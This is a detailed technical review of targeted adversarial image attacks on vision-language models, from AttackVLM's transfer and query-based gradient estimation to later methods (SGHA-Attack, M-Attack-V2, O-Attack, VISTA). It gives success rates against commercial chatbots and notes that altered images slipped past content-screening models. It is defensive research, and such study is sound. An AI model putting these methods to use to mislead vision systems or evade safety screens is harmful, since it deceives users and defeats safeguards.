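*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* is about making a model that answers in free text describe a scene the attacker has picked. This is harder than attacking retrieval, where the attacker only has to push the right caption off the top of a list. Zhao and colleagues posted the paper in May 2023 and presented it at NeurIPS 2023. Reference lists often date it 2024, as does the group's own page for it at Sea AI Lab. Later papers mostly call the method AttackVLM.

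The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 but cannot change the user's text or access the victim model's weights. The attacker can only send images and read the answers, as a customer of a paid service would. Zhao and colleagues chose open models as victims so that others could repeat the experiments, but limited the attacker to this kind of access. They point out that a program can alter pixels automatically, whereas finding a harmful text prompt may take a person's trial and error.

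### Three objectives

Write *x*′ for the altered image, *c* for the target text, and *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ and *E*ₜₑₓₜ for the surrogate's two encoders. The simplest objective pulls the image towards the text in their shared space:

maximise cos( *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ(*x*′), *E*ₜₑₓₜ(*c*) )

Zhao and colleagues call this MF-it, for matching image and text features. An attacker who has picked a sentence rarely has a photograph that fits it, but a public text-to-image model can make a picture *h*(*c*). The objective MF-ii pulls the altered image towards that picture:

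maximise cos( *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ(*x*′), *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ(*h*(*c*)) )

Text matching and image matching need only public models, so standard PGD works for both, and the results are pure transfer results.

The last objective, MF-tt, compares the victim's answer with the target text. If *p*(*x*′, *q*) is the victim's answer to the question *q*, the attacker wants to

maximise cos( *E*ₜₑₓₜ(*p*(*x*′, *q*)), *E*ₜₑₓₜ(*c*) )

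Measuring the victim model's answer directly comes closest to the attacker's goal. But computing the gradient of this measure requires the model's weights, which the attacker lacks, so the attacker estimates the gradient by querying the model.

The strongest attack in the paper starts with picture matching and then refines the image with answer matching, keeping the total change within 8/255. In one example, the original image is a painting of a cat and the target text is "A sea otter with a pearl earring." After the attack, the victim model described a painting of a sea otter in a colourful hoodie. This description has the right animal but no earring, so whether the attack succeeded depends on the measure used.

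### Estimating a gradient from answers

The estimate uses a method called random gradient-free optimisation. Let *S*(*x*′) be the similarity between the victim's answer and the target text. The attacker adds a random pattern δ to the image, scaled by a small number σ, asks the question again and sees how far *S* has moved. After *N* such queries, the estimated gradient is

(1 / *N*σ) · Σₙ [ *S*(*x*′ + σδₙ) − *S*(*x*′) ] · δₙ

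A pattern that raised the score counts in its own direction, and a pattern that lowered it counts in the opposite direction.

Take an image with only two pixels, a current score of 0.40 and σ = 1. The attacker tries four patterns:

| Change to the two pixels | New score | Change in score | Change in score × pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.42 | +0.02 | +0.02, +0.02 |
| +1, −1 | 0.44 | +0.04 | +0.04, −0.04 |
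| −1, +1 | 0.36 | −0.04 | +0.04, −0.04 |
| −1, −1 | 0.38 | −0.02 | +0.02, +0.02 |

The last column averages +0.03 for the left pixel and −0.01 for the right one. Without seeing the model's weights, the attacker has learned from these averages to raise the left pixel and lower the right one.

Real images have far more pixels than the attacker has queries. Suppose the score responds linearly and all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image matter equally. With 100 random patterns, the estimate has the right sign for about 51 per cent of the values. The step can still help, because it changes every value at once and the right changes outnumber the wrong ones by about 3,000.

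Text answers make the estimate worse. If a small change to the image leaves the answer identical, the score stays the same and the attacker learns nothing from that query.

### Set-up and scores

The clean images came from the ImageNet validation set. Zhao and colleagues gave each one a random MSCOCO caption as its target and used Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, to make the target pictures. Text matching and picture matching ran for 100 PGD steps. The query stage ran for eight steps with 100 queries each, or 800 queries per image.

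They judged the answers by CLIP score, which here is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the target text, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. Identical texts score 1. Answers to unaltered images, which were unrelated to the random targets, scored between 0.39 and 0.46, so an attack that achieves nothing will score about 0.4 rather than 0.

| Victim | Parameters | Clean image | Text matching | Picture matching | Picture matching, then queries |
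|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 224 million | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Matching the adversarial image to a target image worked better than matching it to a target text on all six models, which surprised Zhao and colleagues. They suspect that matching to text overfits the surrogate model. Adding queries raised every score further. They conclude that large vision-language models are vulnerable even to an attacker with only black-box access.

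The text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals for each of the five text encoders, although their picture-matching scores differ. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical scores, so one set of text-matching scores is probably a copying error.

### Where transfer worked

The conclusion about black-box access has much stronger support for the attack with queries than for transfer alone. Without queries, picture matching raised LLaVA's score by 0.012 and Img2Prompt's by 0.015. The altered images brought the answers almost no closer to the attacker's target, which is all the score measures, though they may have confused these models in other ways.

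The attack transferred well to BLIP and UniDiffuser, raising the score by about 0.3. In both cases, the attacker may have had access to part of the victim model. Zhao and colleagues used BLIP as a surrogate in a separate white-box test, along with CLIP and ALBEF. For the black-box results, they describe the surrogates only as encoders "such as CLIP", so it is unclear how much BLIP's own encoder contributed to the attack on BLIP.

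The case is clearer for UniDiffuser, whose image encoder *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists as CLIP's ViT-B/32. Zhao and colleagues give the same encoder as their example of a surrogate for picture matching. If they used it here, their attack on UniDiffuser was white-box for the encoder and black-box only for the rest of the model, much like Mei and colleagues' attack on the encoder inside LLaVA. That would also explain why text matching, which barely affected the other models, raised UniDiffuser's score by 0.254.

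On the four other models, picture matching raised the score by at most 0.105.

Wang and colleagues repeated both transfer attacks with the same budget and number of steps, and their results support the same conclusion. On UniDiffuser, they measured 0.665 for text matching and 0.697 for picture matching, almost the same as the original figures. On BLIP-2, they measured 0.751 and 0.758, where Zhao and colleagues had found 0.483 and 0.543.

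The surrogate is a more likely cause of the difference than BLIP-2's larger language model in the repeat, which is unlikely to have made it easier to fool. Wang and colleagues give separate settings for attacks computed on the ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G designs, and they checked the choice of layers on LLaVA, which contains a ViT-L, and BLIP-2, which contains a ViT-G. This suggests that they matched the surrogate to the victim's encoder, perhaps with the same weights. If so, the two sets of results would differ exactly where the surrogates did.

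A third set of measurements shows how much the surrogate matters. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran picture matching with one surrogate encoder at a time, at a budget of 16/255. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack reached the target for 12 per cent of images with CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, 32 per cent with ViT-B/16 and 47 per cent with a CLIP-type encoder trained on the public LAION collection. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same surrogates gave 14, 10 and 27 per cent.

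The victim model's size explains less of the difference in robustness. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2025) found that models with more parameters were less prone to targeted attacks. But in the 2023 results, Img2Prompt resisted transferred attacks about as well as LLaVA, though it has an eighth as many parameters, and MiniGPT-4, the largest of the six models, did worse than both.

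### What the queries added

Transfer is meant to give the query stage of the combined attack a good starting point, but queries added the least where picture matching had already worked. They added only 0.043 on UniDiffuser, compared with 0.142 on LLaVA and 0.315 on Img2Prompt, where picture matching had changed the answers least. Picture matching may have brought the images for these two models close to changing the answers. Or the query stage may not have needed the help, and had more room for improvement on these models.

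Zhao and colleagues directly tested the combination of transfer and query attacks only on UniDiffuser. They divided the perturbation budget of 8/255 between the two in various proportions and found that a mixture did better than either alone. Queries added least on UniDiffuser, so a test on Img2Prompt or LLaVA would have shown more about where the gains came from.

The query stage searches for images that raise the similarity between the answer and the target in a CLIP-type text embedding, and the evaluation reports the same kind of similarity. The score could therefore rise without the answer naming the right objects, for instance if its sentence structure became more like the target's.

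The individual encoder scores suggest that the query stage did not simply overfit to one text encoder. If it had, that encoder's score should have risen far more than the others. The five scores rose by 0.119 to 0.156 on LLaVA and by 0.089 to 0.106 on BLIP-2. However, all five encoders belong to the CLIP family, so they may share the same weaknesses. Scoring the outputs with something other than a CLIP encoder would have been a better test.

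An average CLIP score also doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. LLaVA's 0.542 could mean that every answer moved slightly toward the target, or that a few reached it and the rest did not move. Wang and colleagues report both average CLIP scores and the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to match the target, so a rough conversion is possible. In their experiments, text matching raised LLaVA's average by 0.154 and reached the target on 27.6 per cent of images. The combined attack in the 2023 paper raised LLaVA's average by the same amount, so it may have reached the target on roughly a quarter of images. The true share could well be lower, because the combined attack used the victim's answers to raise the CLIP score, while text matching did not.

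Whether the attack with queries counts as "black-box" depends partly on how the term is defined. Xie and colleagues argue that such attacks can count as grey-box, since the attacker draws information from the victim. The queries make a large practical difference, because the attacker needs 800 answers for each image, all to the question that the user will later ask. As with VLAttack, only someone who sends images to the service directly could meet these conditions, and only if the service did not limit or monitor its users.

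### Other tests and stated limits

Zhao and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget on UniDiffuser. They measured the visible change to the images with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means no difference.

| Budget | LPIPS distance from the clean image |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.013 |
| 4/255 | 0.019 |
| 8/255 | 0.054 |
| 16/255 | 0.116 |
| 64/255 | 0.158 |

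Beyond a certain perturbation size, the image got worse but the answer came no closer to the target, so the researchers chose 8/255 as a reasonable compromise. This result comes from one image and one model, so it is weak evidence about other victim models and does not show that 8/255 is enough for a model with an unfamiliar encoder.

The researchers checked whether the perturbation contains a hidden picture of the target. They amplified the perturbations tenfold and captioned them with UniDiffuser. Neither the captions nor the patterns were related to the target text, so the attack evidently doesn't work by adding a faint image that a person could see at higher contrast.

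To study how the altered image affects a model internally, Zhao and colleagues applied GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that matter most for a given text, to Img2Prompt. The clean photograph showed a teddy bear on a skateboard, and the question asked what the bear was playing in the middle of the road. GradCAM highlighted the skateboard in the clean image but irrelevant background in the altered one. When they replaced the question with the target text, about a black and white bird in snow, the highlighted areas resembled those in the target picture. Img2Prompt seems to have processed the altered image much like the target picture, though Zhao and colleagues caution that GradCAM has known limitations.

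In conversations with MiniGPT-4, the false description persisted over several turns, and the model added details that were in neither the photograph nor the target text. A user who asks follow-up questions might therefore not notice the mistake.

The attack gradually stopped working as Zhao and colleagues added more Gaussian noise to the altered images. They also show two cases in which the victim model described the altered image correctly. They note that picture matching is limited by the quality of the target picture. If Stable Diffusion leaves the pearl earring out of the target picture, the attacker pulls the image towards an otter without one.

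The main limitation they state is that all the experiments were digital, with the altered file fed directly into the model. A robot or self-driving car takes pictures with a camera, and changes in light and angle would distort the perturbation. They left physical attacks to later work.

### The method on newer models

The original attack hardly works on current commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured targeted success rates of 0 to 4 per cent for picture matching on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, even with the perturbation budget doubled to 16/255. Adding about 800 queries per image left the rates at 0 to 3 per cent and raised the time per image from one minute to twenty.

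The query stage failed on the new models, although it produced large gains on Img2Prompt and LLaVA in 2023. This may be because the starting image barely changes the new models' descriptions. If so, the attacker would learn little from small random changes about how to reach the target, and 100 queries per step would be too few to find a way by chance.

### From one target picture to several: SGHA-Attack

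Most later work still pulled an image towards a target in a surrogate's embedding space but dropped the queries. Chain of Attack is an early example. At each step, it has a public model caption the altered image, combines the embeddings of the image and caption, and moves the result towards the target pair and away from the original pair. The attacker can follow the attack's progress by reading the captions, which in one chain began with "A bird in the park" and ended with two boys playing baseball.

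Xie and colleagues report a CLIP score of 0.752 on UniDiffuser with a pure transfer attack, slightly above the 0.743 for picture matching with queries. A transfer attack can therefore do as well as one that makes 800 queries per image, at least on a victim that contains a familiar encoder. The researchers also had a language model rate each answer 0 if it still described the original image, 1 if it matched the target and 0.5 if it did neither.

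Wang and colleagues, who propose SGHA-Attack, argue that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they rely on a single target picture and compare features only at the surrogate's last layer. One picture of a laptop, for example, shows one laptop from one angle, and the attack may copy details that another model ignores.

The attack keeps the text-matching objective and adds three terms:

- It generates a pool of pictures from the target text and keeps the five that the surrogate rates closest to it. A weighted average of the similarities to these five takes the place of the similarity to a single picture.
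- It compares the altered image with the five pictures at intermediate layers too, namely layers 7, 9 and 11 of a ViT-B/32. At each of these, it matches both the class token and the average of the patch vectors.
- It passes intermediate image and text features through the surrogate's own projections into the shared space and pulls them together there.

VLAttack also works on intermediate layers, but it only pushes their features away from those of the original input, whereas SGHA-Attack has to pull them towards a specific target.

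The weights matter less than the description suggests, and the attack in effect takes a plain average of the five pictures. The weight of picture *k* is proportional to exp( *s*ₖ / τ ), where *s*ₖ is its similarity to the target text and τ is 5. A picture with a similarity of 0.35 therefore gets only 2 per cent more weight than one with a similarity of 0.25.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, with MSCOCO captions as targets. The attacks ran for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to match the target. LLaVA-NeXT is a newer model in the LLaVA family, with a language model of about 72 billion parameters.

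| Victim | Text matching | Picture matching | Chain of Attack | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2% | 72.1% | 73.2% | 89.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 94.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7% | 84.0% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.0% | 81.0% | 78.7% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA | 27.6% | 61.0% | 42.4% | 96.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 73.4% |

If the surrogates did match the victims' encoders, these figures apply to an attacker who knows which encoder the victim contains, and we can infer little from them about victims with private encoders. The methods can still be usefully compared, because Wang and colleagues gave all the perturbation attacks the same budget and number of steps. Chain of Attack did not clearly improve on plain picture matching. It was one point better on UniDiffuser and worse on the other five models.

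The intermediate layers contributed most on LLaVA. Adding several target pictures to text matching raised the success rate from 27.6 to 66.1 per cent, while adding the intermediate layers instead raised it to 92.9 per cent. This fits Mei and colleagues' finding that attacks on LLaVA work better through the patch vectors than through the class token, from which CLIP's final embedding comes. The new term directly guides changes to the patch vectors, which matching only the final embedding does not do.

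The term that pulls image and text features together at intermediate layers added very little once the other two terms were in place. On LLaVA it raised the rate from 96.2 to 96.4 per cent, and on BLIP-2 the rate fell from 95.7 to 94.7. The method's first component, "semantic-guided anchor injection", uses several pictures, but on UniDiffuser a single picture gave more than half of the attack's improvement over ordinary picture matching. The CLIP score was 0.697 for ordinary picture matching, 0.742 for the attack with one picture and 0.771 with all five.

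The extra terms do not add much computing time. Each image takes 6.6 seconds on an A100 graphics card, compared with 2.9 for picture matching and 18.4 for Chain of Attack.

SGHA-Attack, which Wang and colleagues describe as robust to common defences, is robust mainly in comparison with other attacks. Saving the altered images as JPEG files at quality 75 cut its targeted success rate from 94.7 to 27.4 per cent on BLIP-2 and from 96.4 to 38.1 per cent on LLaVA. For picture matching, the rate fell to 12.4 and 11.4 per cent on the same two models. On UniDiffuser, SGHA-Attack still succeeded on 77.1 per cent of images. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, so an attacker who cannot control how the file reaches the model would often do much worse than the main results indicate.

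To attack commercial models, Wang and colleagues added their terms to M-Attack, a later method that crops the image at random during the attack, and used three CLIP encoders as surrogates. At 8/255, the combined attack reached the target on 20 per cent of 100 images with GPT-4o, 8 per cent with Gemini-2.0 and 3 per cent with Claude-3.5. At 16/255 and with three times as many steps, the rates rose to 79, 67 and 26 per cent, compared with 47, 45 and 7 per cent for M-Attack alone. The 2023 form of picture matching never reached the target with any of the three models in either setting.

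## Tests on commercial systems, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 form of picture matching hardly works on current commercial systems, but newer transfer attacks do work. In a typical test, researchers use public encoders to alter a photograph, then send it to a paid service and ask for a description. A language model then judges whether the reply fits the target picture the attacker chose. In most of these tests, the attacker sends nothing to the service before the altered photograph.

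Outsiders don't know which image encoder a commercial service uses, or how it resizes or cleans a picture before the model receives it. A high attack success rate therefore shows that the service was vulnerable on the day of the test to an attacker with only public models, but not which part of the system failed. The company may also replace the model a month later.

### From Bard to GPT-5.5

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked four chatbots with images computed on public models. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 22 per cent of images against Google's Bard, 26 per cent against Bing Chat, 45 per cent against GPT-4V and 86 per cent against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. These rates vary too much for a single figure to describe the risk to chatbots in general.

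M-Attack (2025) is a targeted attack. The title of the paper introducing it reports success rates of over 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but Wang and colleagues later measured about half that rate on GPT-4o. At each step, M-Attack matches a random crop of the altered image to a random crop of the target, whereas older attacks matched the whole images. This helps the perturbation carry details of the target as well as its general theme.

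FOA-Attack (2025) also uses local features. It sorts an encoder's patch vectors into a few groups, pairs the groups from the altered image with similar groups from the target, and moves the groups in each pair closer together.

M-Attack-V2 makes M-Attack's crop matching steadier. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2023 evaluation) found that M-Attack's gradients point in nearly unrelated directions from one step to the next. Even two crops that share most of their pixels can give gradients at nearly right angles, because shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch that a vision transformer reads. Cropping the target adds to the problem by changing the goal at each step. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over several crops and replaces the harsh cropping of the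 target with a few similar pictures. These changes raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extends FOA-Attack to create IAU-FOA. The new version gives less weight to groups of patches that have no good counterpart in the target, and varies the image's brightness and colour during the attack. The paper compares it with older methods on 1,000 image pairs at 16/255. All the attacks in the table use the same five surrogates. MPCAttack, also from 2026, combines features from models trained in different ways.

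| Attack | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average of six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| M-Attack | 28.5% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 34.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 35.0% | 34.0% | 58.1% | 39.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| MPCAttack | 45.3% | 67.3% | 72.4% | 58.9% |
| IAU-FOA | 69.6% | 77.6% | 82.2% | 75.0% |

The attacks used the same surrogates, so the differences must come from how each attack used them. The original form of local feature matching raised M-Attack's average by only five points, while steadier crops raised it by 19.

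### O-Attack on ten models

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents O-Attack, which is based on the idea that earlier attacks rely too much on the surrogate's last layer. O-Attack compares the altered image with the target picture and its captions at several late layers, where image and text features already resemble each other. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates as it runs and favours changes on which the surrogates agree. The aim is a perturbation that doesn't depend on the quirks of any one encoder.

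The attack did not query the victim models before the test. The table shows success rates at 16/255 on ten models that Nie and colleagues class as commercial.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
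| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

O-Attack did best on every model, but its lead over M-Attack-V2 ranged from under two points on GLM-4.6V to 31 on GPT-5.4. At least four of the ten models (Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiMo) have public weights, although the attack did not use those weights. The threat looks no smaller without the models that have public weights, since the average for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok was 81 per cent.

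Nobody has published a direct comparison of O-Attack and IAU-FOA. O-Attack's rates are 2 to 10 points higher on the three victims tested in both papers. But Nie and colleagues also measured rates for M-Attack-V2 on those victims that were 8 to 16 points higher than Jia and colleagues did, so O-Attack's higher rates may come from differences in test conditions.

The model names in the table are also not fully reliable. The paper's main results list the Grok model as 4.3, but its list of exact model versions has Grok 4.1 Fast. The paper's "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of the small Flash-Lite model. Nie and colleagues warn against applying a result for one version to others in the same family.

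An attack can count as a success even if the reply still mentions parts of the original picture. In one example, the attack altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble a picture of sheep in a field. GPT-5.4 described three sheep looking out of a trailer, and Claude described them in the back of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 described the picture as a surreal edited image of sheep inside a speedboat. O-Attack succeeded on 49.2 per cent of images against Seed, the lowest rate among the 24 models in the study.

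The altered images also worked when the user asked a specific question. On 300 images from VQAv2, average accuracy across six of the commercial models fell from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent, although the attack used no information about the questions. Nie and colleagues also found that altered images could get past models asked to screen for unsafe content.

M-Attack-V2 also worked on images other than everyday photographs. It succeeded on 97 per cent of chest X-rays with GPT-4o, 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 and 83 per cent with Claude 3.7.

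### Zero queries or 121

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used an attack called VISTA to test whether an attacker does much better when able to question the service beforehand. The attacker covers small areas of the original photograph with grey patches, asks a model about each version, and notes which areas change the answers most. The attacker then computes the perturbation on surrogate models, concentrating the changes in those areas.

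VISTA has two forms. One sends its 121 questions per image to the victim, and the other sends them to an open model on the attacker's own computer. The second is therefore a pure transfer attack. The table gives results for 100 images at 16/255.

| Attack | Queries to the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
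| VISTA, questions to an open model | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Questioning the victim added four to six percentage points. With 100 images, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two forms overlap on every victim, so the true benefit could be close to zero. More questions didn't help much. With 361 queries per image, the rates were 96, 87 and 71 per cent. With 61 queries, they were 90, 79 and 59 per cent, all lower than for the form that put 121 questions to the open model and none to the victim. Knowing how some capable model interprets the picture seems to matter more than knowing how the particular victim does.

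The queries cost between 15 and 21 US cents per image, so price would not stop an attacker. Limiting repeated, nearly identical uploads might stop the attack, but not the version that needs no queries.

On GPT-5 and Gemini, VISTA gained little or nothing over M-Attack and FOA-Attack. (M-Attack's 96 per cent success rate on GPT-5 is far above the 29 per cent that O-Attack reports on GPT-5.4, but the two papers used different victim models and different thresholds for success.) The probing seemed decisive only on Claude, where VISTA's success rate fell from 70 to 19 per cent without it.

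Even that result may depend on the set-up. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9 per cent for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Jia and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both measured about 43 per cent on the same model. If the higher figures are more accurate, VISTA's advantage over older attacks is much smaller than it appears in the table.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many commercial models can reason at length before answering, which might help them detect that a picture doesn't make sense. Three of the papers tested whether this protects them from attacks.

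Nie and colleagues ran O-Attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64 per cent of images without reasoning and on 70 per cent at high effort. They conclude that reasoning can make the errors worse, but the evidence for that is weak. The whole-number rates suggest that the test used about 100 images, and with so few, a six-point difference could easily be chance.

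Zhao and colleagues compared three effort settings on GPT-5:

| Attack | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| FOA-Attack | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

Again, the differences are small and inconsistent. M-Attack-V2 also succeeded on 98 per cent of images with o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In some cases o3 described the middle of the image as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer still followed the target. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because reasoning in words does not change the visual features that the image encoder passes on, so a longer chain of thought starts from the same false evidence.

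Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared VISTA's success with and without reasoning only on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The form of VISTA that doesn't query the victim succeeded on 64 per cent of images in the model's ordinary mode and 60 per cent with extended thinking. It succeeded on 81 per cent with o3 and 57 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, but these two figures don't show the effect of reasoning because neither model was tested with reasoning switched off.

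To count as a success in that test, however, a reply needed a similarity of only 0.3 to the description of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Claude's extended thinking, the average similarity over all images fell from 0.50 to 0.27, a much larger drop than in the success rate. If both averages are right, the successful replies averaged at least 0.6 in the ordinary mode and at most about 0.46 with extended thinking. Extended thinking may therefore have weakened the attack considerably without bringing many replies below the threshold.

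In all these reasoning tests, the model only had to describe the picture, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help a model that had been told to look for tampering.

### Smaller changes to the image

Most of the rates given so far are for a budget of 16/255, twice that of the 2023 evaluation. On six of the ten commercial models, O-Attack's average success rate was 81.4 per cent at 16/255, 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 47.7 per cent at 8/255. The strongest competing attack at each budget reached 69.7, 60.2 and 34.3 per cent respectively.

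The averages do not reflect the large differences between victims, as the results for two other attacks show. This table covers the version of VISTA that queries the victim.

| Attack and victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA on GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| VISTA on Gemini-3.5-Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| VISTA on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 70% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
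| M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Halving VISTA's budget from 16/255 to 8/255 made almost no difference on Grok but nearly stopped the attack on Claude. However, O-Attack succeeded on 40 per cent of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 8/255, under a stricter threshold and without queries, so the model is not safe at that budget.

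The budget matters because people can often see the larger changes. Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each one as clean or perturbed. At 16/255, participants recognised 42 per cent of the altered images and mislabelled 2 per cent of the clean ones. At 8/255, they recognised 27 per cent and mislabelled 7 per cent. Someone scrolling past a picture would probably notice less, but the common description of these attacks as "imperceptible" is too strong at 16/255.

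### Apps, compression and filters

Researchers usually access commercial models through a programming interface, and the public app may process images differently. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy therefore uploaded 100 of VISTA's altered images by hand to the web versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. The attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time overall, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the main test. They don't explain how they selected the 100 images. If they favoured images that had already worked, the 92 per cent shows how many still worked after the app processed them, and is weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed.

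JPEG compression weakens these attacks much less than it weakened SGHA-Attack. At the same quality setting, IAU-FOA's average on six commercial models fell only from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A median filter, which smooths the picture slightly, lowered the average to 60.5 per cent, and the strongest of the six defences Jia and colleagues tried lowered it to 58.7 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues cleaned the pictures with a diffusion model and found that stronger cleaning worked better. A mild setting reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate to 72 per cent on GPT-4o, 56 per cent on Gemini 2.5 and 20 per cent on Claude 3.7. A stronger setting reduced it to between 6 and 8 per cent on all three. At that strength the process nearly redraws the picture, so a service that used it could lose details its users care about. The attacks in these tests were not designed to survive the cleaning, and one that was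 might succeed more often.

### From one version to the next

A new model can be easier to fool than the one it replaces. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues repeated their test on five newer models with the same 1,000 image pairs. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 38.3 per cent of images with GPT-5.4 and 45.4 per cent with GPT-5.5.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 55.7% |
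| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The GPT models became somewhat easier to fool and then harder. Claude Opus 5 was slightly harder to fool than Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to fool than 3.5 Flash. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.6's image encoder, its training data, or the way the service prepares pictures. Any of these could explain the drop in successful attacks, but tests from outside can't show which one did.

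Zhao and colleagues first posted the M-Attack-V2 paper in February 2026, and a later revision covers the newest models with published results. All the rates below are for a perturbation limit of 16/255. The last column shows the results of repeating the M-Attack-V2 test on ten times as many image pairs.

| Victim | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2 with two extra surrogates, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
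|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% | 88% |

The figures for 1,000 pairs are safer to rely on than those for 100. On GPT-6 Luna, the paper reports 76 per cent for M-Attack-V2 in its main comparison but 58 per cent in a later test of the budget's effect, apparently with the same settings. Repeated tests on 100 pairs can evidently differ by more than the gap between some competing attacks.

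Even so, the GPT-6 models resist these attacks better than the other three. M-Attack succeeded on 98 per cent of images with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort but on only 40 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Part of that fall may come from a change of judge, since GPT-4o scored the older test and GPT-6.1 Sol the newer one. The judge changed in the same way between the tests on Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 67 to 97 per cent. A stricter judge could not have caused both the fall and the rise, so at least one of these model families probably became easier or harder to fool with an altered image.

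## Why attacks transfer: theory and measurements of representations

Tests on commercial systems show that images computed on public encoders can fool private models, but not why. Researchers need to inspect a model's weights to study the reasons, so most of the evidence comes from open models and small image classifiers.

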